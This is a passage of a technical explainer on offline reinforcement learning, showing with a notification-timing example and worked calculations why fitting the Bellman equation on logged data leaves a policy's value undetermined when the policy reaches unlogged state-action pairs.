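# Why solving the Bellman equation on incomplete data does not determine a policy's value

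## What a value function fitted to logged data has to satisfy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision brings an immediate reward and also changes the situation in which the next one is made. In its textbook form, a program learns by trying actions and observing what follows. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines offline, or batch, reinforcement learning as learning from historical data alone, with no further interaction with the environment. This is useful in settings such as clinical trials and online advertising, where new data are slow or expensive to gather and a bad trial decision can harm people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) adds that an accurate simulator is hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment,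 while the system already produces records in ordinary use.

Policy evaluation means estimating how well a rule for making decisions would do, often from records of decisions that a different rule made. Many methods for it rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a decision to the value of the next one. Over all possible situations and actions, the equation has exactly one solution, the true value of the rule, but a log contains only some of those situations and actions.

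### A log of notifications

LinkedIn sends its members phone notifications, some of which can wait a day, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that times these messages. It keeps a queue for each member and decides at fixed intervals whether to send the message at the top. A message may bring the member back to the site within hours, but sending too many tires people and leads some to switch notifications off, so part of the harm from a message may come weeks later.

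The formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, and its parts are easy to pick out here.

- The **state** $s$ is everything that the system takes into account at the moment of decision: how many messages are waiting, how many went out in the past 24 hours, when the member last visited, and so on.
- The **action** $a$ is to send or to hold.
- The **reward** $r$ is a visit to the site before the next decision, which counts as 1 (no visit counts as 0); $r(s,a)$ stands for its expected size.
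- The **transition probabilities** $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each possible next state $s'$.
- The **discount factor** $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how fast a reward loses weight with delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a visit ten steps from now counts for about a third of a visit now.
- A **policy** $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

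A state-action pair, or just a pair, is a state together with one action that the system could take in it. The Markov assumption is that the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current pair. The designer has to include enough information in the state to justify this assumption, which is why Yuan and colleagues use so many features.

LinkedIn's earlier policy worked with a threshold. A statistical model predicted the member's chance of visiting with the message and without it, and the system sent the message if the relative gain was large enough. Suppose now that someone proposes a lower threshold, so that more messages go out. Would members visit more over the coming weeks, or would they tire of it? The quantity that answers this is the Q-function of the proposed policy,

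$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start with } (s,a),\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\big],$$

the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The action $a$ need not be one that $\pi$ would choose; only the later actions come from $\pi$. Averaging $Q^\pi$ over the states in which members start, with the first action also drawn from $\pi$, gives one number for the whole policy, its value $J(\pi)$.

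### One equation for every pair

The infinite sum looks awkward, but everything after its first term is again a discounted sum of rewards, one that starts a step later from the next pair. Splitting off the first reward therefore gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

Suppose that sending a message to a certain member brings a visit with probability 0.3, after which the policy's next action has value 4. With probability 0.7 the member ignores the message, and the policy's next action has value 2. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of sending is $0.3 + 0.9 \times (0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 2) = 2.64$. The Bellman equation holds at every state-action pair, including pairs whose action the policy would never take.

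That $Q^\pi$ satisfies the equation follows from the way it came about. It is less obvious that nothing else does. To see it, treat the right-hand side as an operation on functions. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ takes any function $f$ that assigns a number to each pair, and returns a new one:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ comes from the transition probabilities and $a'$ from the policy. A solution of the Bellman equation is a function that the operator leaves unchanged. Now take two bounded functions $f$ and $g$, apply the operator to both and subtract. The reward is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

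$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi g)(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[f(s',a') - g(s',a')\big].$$

The right-hand side is $\gamma$ times an average of differences between $f$ and $g$, and an average cannot be larger than the largest number that goes into it. So

$$\max_{s,a} \big|\mathcal{T}^\pi f - \mathcal{T}^\pi g\big| \;\le\; \gamma \max_{s,a} \big|f - g\big|.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are never more than 10 apart and $\gamma = 0.9$, then after one application of the operator they are never more than 9 apart. If both solve the equation at every pair, the operator changes neither, so their largest difference $m$ satisfies $m \le \gamma m$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $m$ must be zero, and $f$ and $g$ are the same function. David Blackwell proved the shrinking property in 1965 for the related equation that takes the best available action at each step, according to Rawat (2026),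 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

The argument also shows that we can compute the solution by applying the operator repeatedly to any starting function. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so 22 applications are enough to guarantee that it falls to a tenth of its initial size at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 230 are enough at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) state the same fact in linear algebra in *Reinforcement Learning*. With finitely many pairs, the Bellman equation is a linear system with one equation and one unknown for each pair, so it has as many equations as unknowns. Its solution is $Q^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r$, where the matrix $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from one pair to another under the policy. The averaging argument above shows that the inverse exists. That argument uses the fact that the next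 pair $(s',a')$ is always one of the pairs at which the equation holds.

### Two kinds of error, and where the policy spends its time

An analyst never has $Q^\pi$ itself, only some fitted function $Q$. Its value error at a pair is the distance from the truth,

$$\Delta_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a),$$

and its Bellman error is the left side of the Bellman equation minus the right side, with the fitted function in both places:

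$$\epsilon_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

In the invented example, a fitted value of 3 for sending has a Bellman error of $3 - 2.64 = 0.36$ if the fitted values one step later are 4 and 2. This doesn't show how close 3 is to the true value, because 4 and 2 are themselves estimates. We want to know the value error, but we can seldom measure it without access to the true process. The Bellman error is an attractive substitute because it depends only on the fitted function, the rewards and the transitions, so it seems possible to compute from data. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies how good a substitute it is, and restates uniqueness as the result that the Bellman error is zero at all pairs if and only if the value error is zero at all pairs.

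To connect the two errors pair by pair takes one more definition. The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends at each pair,

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy's first pair gets a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and the first 22 steps together about 0.9. The policy's value is its average reward under the occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. Counting from a particular pair $(s,a)$ instead of from the usual starting states gives the conditional occupancy $d^\pi(\cdot \mid s,a)$.

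Subtracting the Bellman equation for $Q^\pi$ from the definition of the Bellman error gives

$$\Delta_Q(s,a) = \epsilon_Q(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\Delta_Q(s',a')\big].$$

This is again a Bellman equation, with the Bellman error in the place of the reward. The value error at a pair is therefore the discounted sum of the Bellman errors that the policy meets from there on, or, as Fujimoto and colleagues write it,

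$$\Delta_Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s',a') \sim d^\pi(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\epsilon_Q(s',a')\big].$$

Pairs that the policy never reaches from $(s,a)$ have no weight in this average. Every pair that it does reach has some.

### Estimating one policy from another's records

The target policy is the one whose value we want, and the behaviour policy is the one that chose the actions in the log. In the notification case, the target policy uses the lower threshold and the behaviour policy uses the old one. The data are transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, which record the state, the system's action, whether the member visited, and the state at the next decision. Estimating the target policy's value from such a log is called off-policy evaluation. Adding up the logged rewards would instead estimate the value of the old threshold.

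Importance sampling reweights the log, counting a member's whole history more heavily the more likely the target policy was to make the same choices. It does not use the Bellman equation, and it is unbiased when the behaviour policy gives some chance to every action the target might take. It does badly over long sequences because the weights for each decision multiply. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, in which the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin at each step and the target always takes the same action. After 20 decisions, only about one logged history in a million agrees with the target throughout, and every other history gets weight zero. The problem itself is easy, since a modest log is enough to estimate the reward from each action.

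The Bellman equation can use the data that reweighting discards. What a member does after receiving a message in a given state does not depend on which rule sent it, so a transition logged under the old policy is sound evidence about the reward and next state under the new one. Only the next action has to come from the target policy, and it need not be in the log because the analyst can look up what the policy would do in $s'$. This assumes that the state includes whatever influenced both the logged decision and its outcome. If the old rule also used something that the log omits, the comparison is confounded, and Rawat points out that more varied data do not fix this. There are two common ways to turn this idea into a fitting procedure.

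Bellman residual minimisation (BRM), which goes back to a 1995 paper by Leemon Baird, takes the equation at its word and makes the two sides as nearly equal as it can on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BRM}}(Q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \Big(Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big)\Big)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) runs a series of ordinary regressions. In each round it predicts a target computed from a frozen copy $\bar{Q}$ of the previous fit, and then replaces the copy with the new fit:

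$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FQE}}(Q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \Big(Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The two formulas differ only by a bar, which determines which values can be adjusted to reduce the loss. Suppose a single transition has reward 1, the logged pair's current value is 4, the next pair's is 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The right-hand side is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, which leaves a gap of 6. FQE can close this gap only by raising the 4 to 10, because it holds the next pair's value constant during the regression. BRM can change both values. With a separate table entry for each pair and only this transition to fit, gradient descent on the BRM loss raises the logged pair's value to about 7.3 and lowers the next pair's to about 7.0, at which point the two sides agree. The next pair's value changed because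 that helped balance the equation, although the log contained no new information about that pair. In a neural network, fitting one pair also shifts the values of others, so the next pair's value may drift under FQE too, but within a round that drift does not reduce the FQE loss at this transition.

BRM and FQE correspond to the two uses of the operator in the previous part. BRM solves for the function that the operator leaves unchanged, while each round of FQE approximates one application of the operator. If the data contained many records of every pair, and each pair had its own table entry, the FQE rounds would converge to $Q^\pi$ at the rate $\gamma$. BRM has a further problem when the next state is random. The loss above uses one sampled next state per record, and Jiang and Xie show that its average equals the squared Bellman error plus a noise term that depends on $Q$, so minimising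 the loss is not the same as minimising the squared Bellman error. Baird's remedy was to draw two independent next states from the same pair, which is possible with a simulator but generally not with logged data.

### The two standard worries

Coverage is the extent to which logged data include the state-action pairs that a policy visits. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes covering a single policy from covering all policies, which is much harder. In Go, for example, almost every pair can be reached by some policy. A log collected only under LinkedIn's old threshold would contain no messages sent when the predicted gain was small, so it would not cover a policy that uses the lower threshold. Yuan and colleagues collected their training data with a controlled amount of exploration.

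The other worry is the deadly triad, three ingredients that are each useful but can together make value estimates diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), following the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, lists them as function approximation, where one adjustable formula such as a neural network replaces a table of separate values; bootstrapping, where the training target contains the current estimate of the next pair's value; and off-policy data. FQE on a log usually has all three. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in which FQE diverges even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class of functions that contains $Q^\pi$.

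Divergence is usually easy to see because the fitted values grow without limit. Suppose instead that the fit converges, the log has enough records of each pair it contains to make noise negligible, and the fitted function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly at all of those pairs. Rawat distinguishes between computing a value, which starts from a fully specified process, and identifying it, which means that the assumptions and the observed data allow only one answer. The convergence of Bellman iteration concerns computation. The uniqueness proof required the equation to hold at every pair, including every next pair, so it leaves open what follows about the policy's value when the equation holds only at the logged pairs.

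## Which values the logged transitions determine

Suppose the analyst knows the exact expected reward and transition probabilities at every state-action pair in the log, and nothing about the other pairs. Let $O$ be the set of observed pairs and $U$ the set of unobserved ones. In a deterministic environment, where a pair always leads to the same reward and next state, one record per pair is enough to justify this assumption. With random transitions it may take infinitely many, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Any ambiguity that remains under this assumption comes from $U$ alone, and more records of the same pairs would not remove it.

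### A log in which one action never occurs

The example has two states, A and B, a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards between 0 and 1. State A has one action, go, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. State B has two actions, $x$ and $y$. Action $y$ gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A. The log contains many records of $y$ and none of $x$, but the target policy always takes $x$ in B. Every run starts in A, so the policy's value $J(\pi)$ equals $Q^\pi(A,\text{go})$.

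Suppose a LinkedIn member is in state A when visiting regularly and in state B after going quiet. In state B, the old rule always held back its messages (action $y$), and the member came back at the next step. A proposed new rule would send a message in state B instead (action $x$).

Write $z$ for the value that a fitted function gives to the missing pair, $Q(B,x)$. The Bellman equation at $(A,\text{go})$ is

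$$Q(A,\text{go}) = 1 + 0.9\left(\tfrac12\, Q(A,\text{go}) + \tfrac12\, z\right),$$

and solving it for $Q(A,\text{go})$ gives

$$Q(A,\text{go}) = \frac{1 + 0.45\,z}{0.55} \approx 1.82 + 0.82\,z.$$

The equation at $(B,y)$ gives $Q(B,y) = 0.9\,Q(A,\text{go}) \approx 1.64 + 0.74\,z$. The log supplies no further equations, so there are two equations for three unknowns. The third equation, at $(B,x)$, would require the reward and next state that follow $x$, which the log does not contain.

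With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a discounted sum lies between 0 and 10, so $z$ can be anything in that range. The policy's value can then be anything from 1.82 to 10. Perfect knowledge of two of the three pairs therefore excludes only the bottom 18 percent of the range that was possible before seeing any data.

The value of $(B,y)$ is also undetermined and could be anywhere from 1.64 to 9, even if the log holds a million records of that pair. This is because $Q^\pi(B,y)$ is the value of taking $y$ once and following the target policy from then on. The action $y$ leads to A, which eventually leads back to B, where the target policy takes $x$.

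### One free number for each unobserved pair

The same bookkeeping works for any finite number of pairs. List the observed pairs first and the unobserved ones after them, and split the transition matrix $P^\pi$ accordingly. Its rows for observed pairs fall into two blocks: $P_{OO}$ holds the moves to other observed pairs and $P_{OU}$ the moves to unobserved ones. The analyst knows both blocks, because the log gives the next states and the target policy gives the action in each of them. The Bellman equation on the observed rows is

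$$Q_O = r_O + \gamma P_{OO}\,Q_O + \gamma P_{OU}\,Q_U,$$

and collecting the terms in $Q_O$ gives

$$Q_O = (I - \gamma P_{OO})^{-1}\left(r_O + \gamma P_{OU}\,Q_U\right).$$

The inverse exists because each row of $P_{OO}$ adds up to at most 1, so the powers $\gamma^k P_{OO}^k$ shrink towards zero and their sum over all $k$ is the inverse. Each choice of $Q_U$ therefore determines exactly one $Q_O$ that satisfies every equation the log supplies. The functions that are Bellman-consistent on the data, meaning that they have zero Bellman error at every observed pair, form a family with one free number per unobserved pair. The linear system of Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues has as many equations as unknowns, but here the rows for $U$ are missing.

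In the example, with the observed pairs in the order $(A,\text{go})$, $(B,y)$,

$$P_{OO} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{OU} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the formula returns the two expressions in $z$ found by hand.

Writing the inverse as a sum also shows what the coefficients mean. The matrix that multiplies $Q_U$ is

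$$W = \gamma P_{OU} + \gamma^2 P_{OO}P_{OU} + \gamma^3 P_{OO}^2 P_{OU} + \cdots.$$

The term with $\gamma^{k+1}$ contains the probability that the policy stays among observed pairs for $k$ steps and then reaches a particular unobserved pair. Each entry of $W$ is therefore the average discount factor when the policy first reaches an unobserved pair, with runs that never reach it counted as zero. Starting from A, this average is $0.45 + 0.45^2 + 0.45^3 + \cdots = 0.82$. The constant 1.82 is the discounted reward the policy collects before that moment.

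An observed pair has a determined value if every function that is Bellman-consistent on the data gives it the same value. If the policy cannot reach $U$ from the pair, the pair's row in $W$ is zero, so its value does not depend on the free numbers and the log determines it. If the policy can reach $U$, some entry in the row is positive, and changing the corresponding free number changes the pair's value. How often the log contains the pair makes no difference. The analyst can check reachability without estimating any value, by starting at the pair and following every move that has positive probability under the target policy until each path returns to a pair already visited or reaches a missing pair.

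For every $z$ from 0 to 10, the consistent function with $Q(B,x) = z$ is the value function of some legitimate environment that agrees with the log, so none of these functions can be ruled out as impossible. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup construct a substitute environment that copies the recorded transitions and sends every unobserved pair to an extra terminal state with a one-time reward. If that reward is $z$, the consistent function with $Q(B,x) = z$ is the exact value function of the substitute. A one-time reward above 1 would break the rule that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the reward can be spread out. The missing pair gives $0.1z$ and leads to a new state that gives $0.1z$ at every step forever, so the discounted total is still $z$. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup also use their construction to describe Q-learning, a method that learns the value of the best available action. When Q-learning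 runs on a fixed log with a separate table entry for each pair, it converges to the optimal values of a substitute whose one-time rewards are the initial table entries for the unobserved pairs, because no record updates those entries.

### Where the error in the policy's value comes from

The free numbers show that the estimate can be wrong. For any bounded function $f$, let $J_f(\pi)$ be the value that someone would report on the strength of $f$: its average over the starting states, with the first action drawn from $\pi$. The value error at a single pair, as derived earlier, is the average Bellman error under the conditional occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. Averaging that formula over the starting pairs gives an identity that Jiang and Xie call Bellman error telescoping:

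$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[\epsilon_f(s,a)\big].$$

This is an equation, with no absolute value or square that would turn it into a bound. If $f$ is Bellman-consistent on the data, its Bellman error is zero on $O$, and only the missing pairs remain:

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{(s,a)\in U} d^\pi(s,a)\,\epsilon_f(s,a).$$

The log determines the policy's value exactly when $d^\pi(U) = 0$, that is, when the policy spends no time at missing pairs. In that case the right side is zero for every consistent $f$, so they all give the policy its true value. When $d^\pi(U) > 0$, some run from the starting states reaches a missing pair. Raising all the free numbers by 1 then raises $J_f(\pi)$ by the average discount at first arrival, which is positive, so two consistent functions give the policy different values.

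To test the identity on the example, suppose that $x$, like $y$, pays 0 and leads to A. Then the true $Q^\pi(B,x)$ is $0.9\,Q^\pi(A,\text{go})$, and the equation at A gives $Q^\pi(A,\text{go}) = 1/0.145 = 6.90$. The policy moves from A to B half the time, and the discount is 0.9 per step, so B has 0.45 times the occupancy of A. The two occupancies add up to 1, so A has 0.69 and the missing pair $(B,x)$ has 0.31.

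| Value given to $(B,x)$ | Bellman error at both observed pairs | Reported value of the policy | Bellman error at $(B,x)$ | Error from the identity | Reported minus true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.82 | −1.64 | −5.08 | 1.82 − 6.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.91 | −0.32 | −0.99 | 5.91 − 6.90 |
| 6.21 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 | 0 | 6.90 − 6.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.10 | 10 − 6.90 |

In the first row, the Bellman error at the missing pair is $0 - 0.9 \times 1.82 = -1.64$, and $10 \times 0.31 \times (-1.64) = -5.08$ using unrounded factors. In the last row, the Bellman error is 1, but the error in the value is three times as large because the policy visits B repeatedly and, under the identity, each visit contributes to the error.

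Someone with only the log can compute the second and third columns but not the fourth, which requires the reward and next state of $x$. Holding out part of the log for testing would not help, because it contains the same pairs and all four functions would have zero Bellman error on it.

The occupancy 0.31 depends on the guess about $x$. If $x$ kept the member in B, the policy would spend 82 percent of its discounted time there. But whether the occupancy of $U$ is zero doesn't depend on a guess, because every pair a run visits before its first missing pair is observed, and the transitions from observed pairs are known.

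### Any error, at pairs inside the log

Corollary 1 of Fujimoto and colleagues (2022) formalizes this failure. Suppose a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ lacks a pair $(s',a')$ that the policy reaches from some pair $(s,a)$ in $\mathcal{D}$, so that $d^\pi(s',a' \mid s,a) > 0$. Then there are a function $Q$ and a number $C > 0$ such that $Q$ has zero Bellman error at every pair in $\mathcal{D}$ but a value error of $C$ at some pair in $\mathcal{D}$. Because this value error occurs at a pair in the dataset, the failure is not limited to bad extrapolation to unfamiliar actions.

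Their proof takes the formula for the value error at one pair and splits its sum of Bellman errors into logged and missing pairs. The matrix derivation gives a little more. Subtracting the equation for $Q^\pi$ from the one for $Q$ removes the rewards and leaves

$$\Delta_O = W\,\Delta_U,$$

so the value errors at observed pairs are weighted sums of those at missing pairs. Any $C$ is therefore possible, positive or negative. To produce an error of 1,000 at $(A,\text{go})$, add $1{,}000/0.82$, or about 1,222, to the true value of $(B,x)$ and let the equations do the rest. A known range for the rewards limits this freedom. If $x$ in fact acts like $y$, values of $z$ between 0 and 10 allow errors at A between −5.08 and 3.10 and no others. An ordinary squared loss on logged transitions has no such limit built in.

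Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a process of two states in which every reward is zero, so that every true value is zero too. The dataset holds one transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. Choose any number $C$ and set

$$Q(s_0,a) = C, \qquad Q(s_1,a) = C/\gamma.$$

Setting $Q(s_0,a) = C$ and $Q(s_1,a) = C/\gamma$ gives a Bellman error of $C - \gamma \cdot C/\gamma = 0$ at the logged pair, but a value error of $C$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the values 90 and 100 fit the single record perfectly even though every reward in the environment is zero. Setting $Q(s_0,a) = 0$ and $Q(s_1,a) = -C/\gamma$ instead makes the logged pair's value exactly right and its Bellman error $C$. In both cases, the Bellman error at $s_0$ depends on the value at $s_1$, and the dataset has no transition from $s_1$. The corollary only shows that such functions exist, and which of them a fitting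 procedure returns depends on the procedure.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had proved three years earlier that, for deterministic environments and values learned in a table, the evaluation is exact for all reward functions if and only if every pair that the policy visits is in the log. If a visited pair is missing, the theorem rules out a method that is right whatever the rewards are, but it does not rule out a lucky guess. An analyst who guessed 6.21 for $(B,x)$ would be right in the environment where $x$ acts like $y$.

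### The same log, another policy

Now evaluate the policy that takes $y$ in B. The equations at the two observed pairs become

$$Q(A,\text{go}) = 1 + 0.45\,Q(A,\text{go}) + 0.45\,Q(B,y), \qquad Q(B,y) = 0.9\,Q(A,\text{go}).$$

The two equations have two unknowns and do not involve $z$. Their solution is $Q(A,\text{go}) = 6.90$ and $Q(B,y) = 6.21$. The matrix $P_{OU}$ is zero for this policy because it never moves to a missing pair. The data do not determine the policy's Q-function at $(B,x)$, but its value does not depend on that entry.

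Whether a log is good enough depends on which policies' values it must determine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for finding a good policy from records in which hidden factors influenced the decisions. One method requires the data to identify the value of the best policy but not of the other candidates, while another requires them to identify the value of every candidate.

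The policy that takes $y$ has value 6.90. The policy that takes $x$ has the same value if $x$ acts like $y$. Reporting 6.90 for the second policy from this log therefore assumes that sending a message to a quiet member does the same as holding it back. That assumption may be reasonable, but it does not come from the data.

### Two environments behind one log

An analyst might hope that a cleverer method could extract more from the same records. The following argument excludes that for every method at once, including those that do not use the Bellman equation. Consider two environments that agree on everything the log contains. In both, go pays 1 and leads to A or B with equal probability, and $y$ pays 0 and leads to A. They differ only in $x$:

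- In the low environment, $x$ pays 0 and leaves the process in B. The member ignores every message and stays away. The true value of $(B,x)$ satisfies $z = 0.9z$, so it is 0, and the policy is worth 1.82.
- In the high environment, $x$ pays 1 and leaves the process in B. The member visits after every message. Here $z = 1 + 0.9z$, so $z$ is 10, and the policy is worth 10.

The old rule always took $y$ in B. Every record in its log therefore comes from a pair at which the two environments are identical, and any particular log is exactly as probable in one as in the other. A method that computes its estimate $\hat J$ from the log must then produce the same estimates, with the same probabilities, in both. Whatever number it produces, the distances to the two truths satisfy

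$$|\hat J - 1.82| + |\hat J - 10| \ge 8.18.$$

The average errors in the two environments also add up to at least 8.18, so the average error is at least 4.09 in at least one of them. More records from the old rule would not lower this bound, because they would only sharpen estimates of probabilities that the argument already treats as known.

A model-based method estimates the transition table and simulates the policy, so it must fill in a row for $x$ before it can start. Per-decision importance sampling, which reweights each reward by the choices up to that point only, requires no explicit assumption about $x$. It gives every history weight zero from its first action in B, and its average result is 1.82. That is the correct answer in the low environment and the lowest possible answer in every other.

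*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) applies the same device to the choice of a policy. In its example, one action leads to a state whose actions the data do not cover, and the true environment is one of two possibilities. The two environments have the same optimal value in every state, and the method under study is given these values. Even with infinite data, it can still choose the action that leads to the uncovered state. If it does, it has a constant probability of then picking a very bad action, because knowing the best action's value does not show which action is best.

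Both arguments also apply when the logging rule can take the missing action but by chance never does. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives the usual coverage condition, which requires that the behaviour policy have a positive probability of visiting every pair that the target policy visits, and adds that a finite dataset may still miss some of these pairs. Suppose the old rule had sent a message to quiet members at random, with probability 0.001 at each decision, and the log contains 1,000 decisions in B. With probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 0.37, the log contains no message sent in B, and the low and high environments again produce identical data. The worst-case average error is therefore at least $0.37 \times 4.09$, or about 1.5, although the coverage condition holds.

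*Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) uses this conditional form of the argument. In its construction, a chance event in the first recorded run can leave the rest of the data unable to separate two environments. The event has probability 1/2, so a learner that errs with probability below $\delta$ in the first environment errs there with probability below $2\delta$ when the event occurs. The data then look the same in the second environment, so the learner gives the same answers there. Answers that are right in the first environment are wrong in the second, so no learner does well in both.

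Information about $x$ would help. If the environment were deterministic at $(B,x)$, a single record showing that $x$ gives reward 0 and leads to A would move that pair from $U$ to $O$ and fix the policy's value at 6.90. Without such data, the missing information has to come from outside the log. In a setting with a separate value for each pair, *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats sufficient exploration by the logging policy as always necessary for an estimator that approaches the truth as the data grow. Steier's survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), similarly concludes that a policy cannot be reliably improved without further assumptions when it visits pairs to which the data give no weight. Such an assumption can tie pairs together, for instance by making values linear in a few features. The data then need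 to cover the features that the policy visits. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and Huang (2026) try to state this requirement in a single form in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*.

The outside information can also be a prior. Yu and colleagues train a neural network on many synthetic decision problems whose true policy values they can compute. The network then receives a new log and a target policy and predicts the policy's value in one pass. They prove that the ideal predictor returns the policy's average value over all the training problems that could have produced the information it receives, weighted by how probable each problem is, and they note that this does not require identifying the environment. If the training problems consisted of the low and the high environment in equal numbers, the ideal prediction for the running example would be 5.91, which is off by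 4.09 in both. This prediction still minimizes expected squared error, provided that the new problem comes from the same mixture. They state the condition for the predictor to remain optimal on new problems as requiring that the average value given the same information be the same there as in training. We cannot check this from the log, for the reason already given.

### When a missing pair does no harm

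Almost every log lacks most of the state-action pairs that are possible in principle, and most of these gaps are harmless. A missing pair does not matter, for example, if the target policy never reaches it. A log with no messages sent at three in the morning is complete for any policy that never sends at that hour and never reaches another missing pair. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) makes the same distinction among assumptions for learning a good policy. The strongest, uniform coverage, requires the behaviour policy to try every pair. Single-policy coverage requires it to cover only the pairs that one optimal policy reaches.

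Reachability is measured from the states where the policy will be used, which may differ from the states where the log begins. A log of long-standing members may determine a policy's value for them but not for newcomers, whose first states never occur in the records. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup give conditions under which the data determine the value of at least one policy. They call a log coherent if every next state in it is also the start of a recorded transition, unless the process ends there. If the environment is deterministic and a coherent log contains the starting state, there is always a policy that stays inside the data by taking an action recorded in each state it reaches.

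A second kind of harmless gap occurs when the process ends, for example when a member closes the account. The log contains no actions after that point, but none are needed because the value from there on is zero by definition. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value zero to every state without a recorded action, and one of its proofs assumes that all such states are terminal.

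A record that stops because data collection ended is easy to confuse with one that ends in a terminal state. If collection ended on a Friday, each member's last state has no recorded action, but the member continued past it. Setting that state's value to zero replaces a free number with a guess at the bottom of its range. In the running example, treating B as terminal gives the policy a value of 1.82, and nothing in the result shows that data are missing. Fujimoto and colleagues faced this problem in their experiments on simulated robots, where every run stops after at most 1,000 steps. They counted a state as terminal only if the run ended before that limit, because the limit is part of the test set-up and not of the robot's state.

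The analyst can also know the reward and transition probabilities of a pair that is absent from the log. If the queue is empty, sending and holding have the same effect, so the analyst can copy these quantities from one action to the other. The pair then belongs in $O$, since the derivation doesn't depend on how the quantities became known. Copying must be justified by how the system works. Similar names or numbers for two actions don't justify it, as the case of $x$ and $y$ shows.

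Some missing pairs can change the policy's value only slightly. The weight of a free number is the average discount when the policy first reaches its pair, so a missing pair that the policy can reach only in 44 steps or more has a weight of at most $0.9^{44}$, a little under 0.01. With values between 0 and 10, it can move the policy's value by less than 0.1. The same holds for a pair that the policy reaches soon but in only one run out of a hundred. The analyst can compute these weights from the target policy and the known transitions in $O$ alone. The bound depends strongly on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a first arrival after 44 steps still has a weight of 0.64, and values range up to 100.

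## Measuring how well the data cover the policy

A single new record can change whether the target policy reaches a missing pair. If the old rule sent a message to a quiet member just once, the pair $(B,x)$ counts as observed. But if members respond differently to the same message, one response is a poor estimate of the average. A useful measure of coverage has to reflect how much data there is at the pairs the policy visits, not just whether there is any.

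### A ratio for each pair

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the pair's share of the data. Jiang and Xie divide the policy's occupancy by this share and take the largest ratio over all pairs:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

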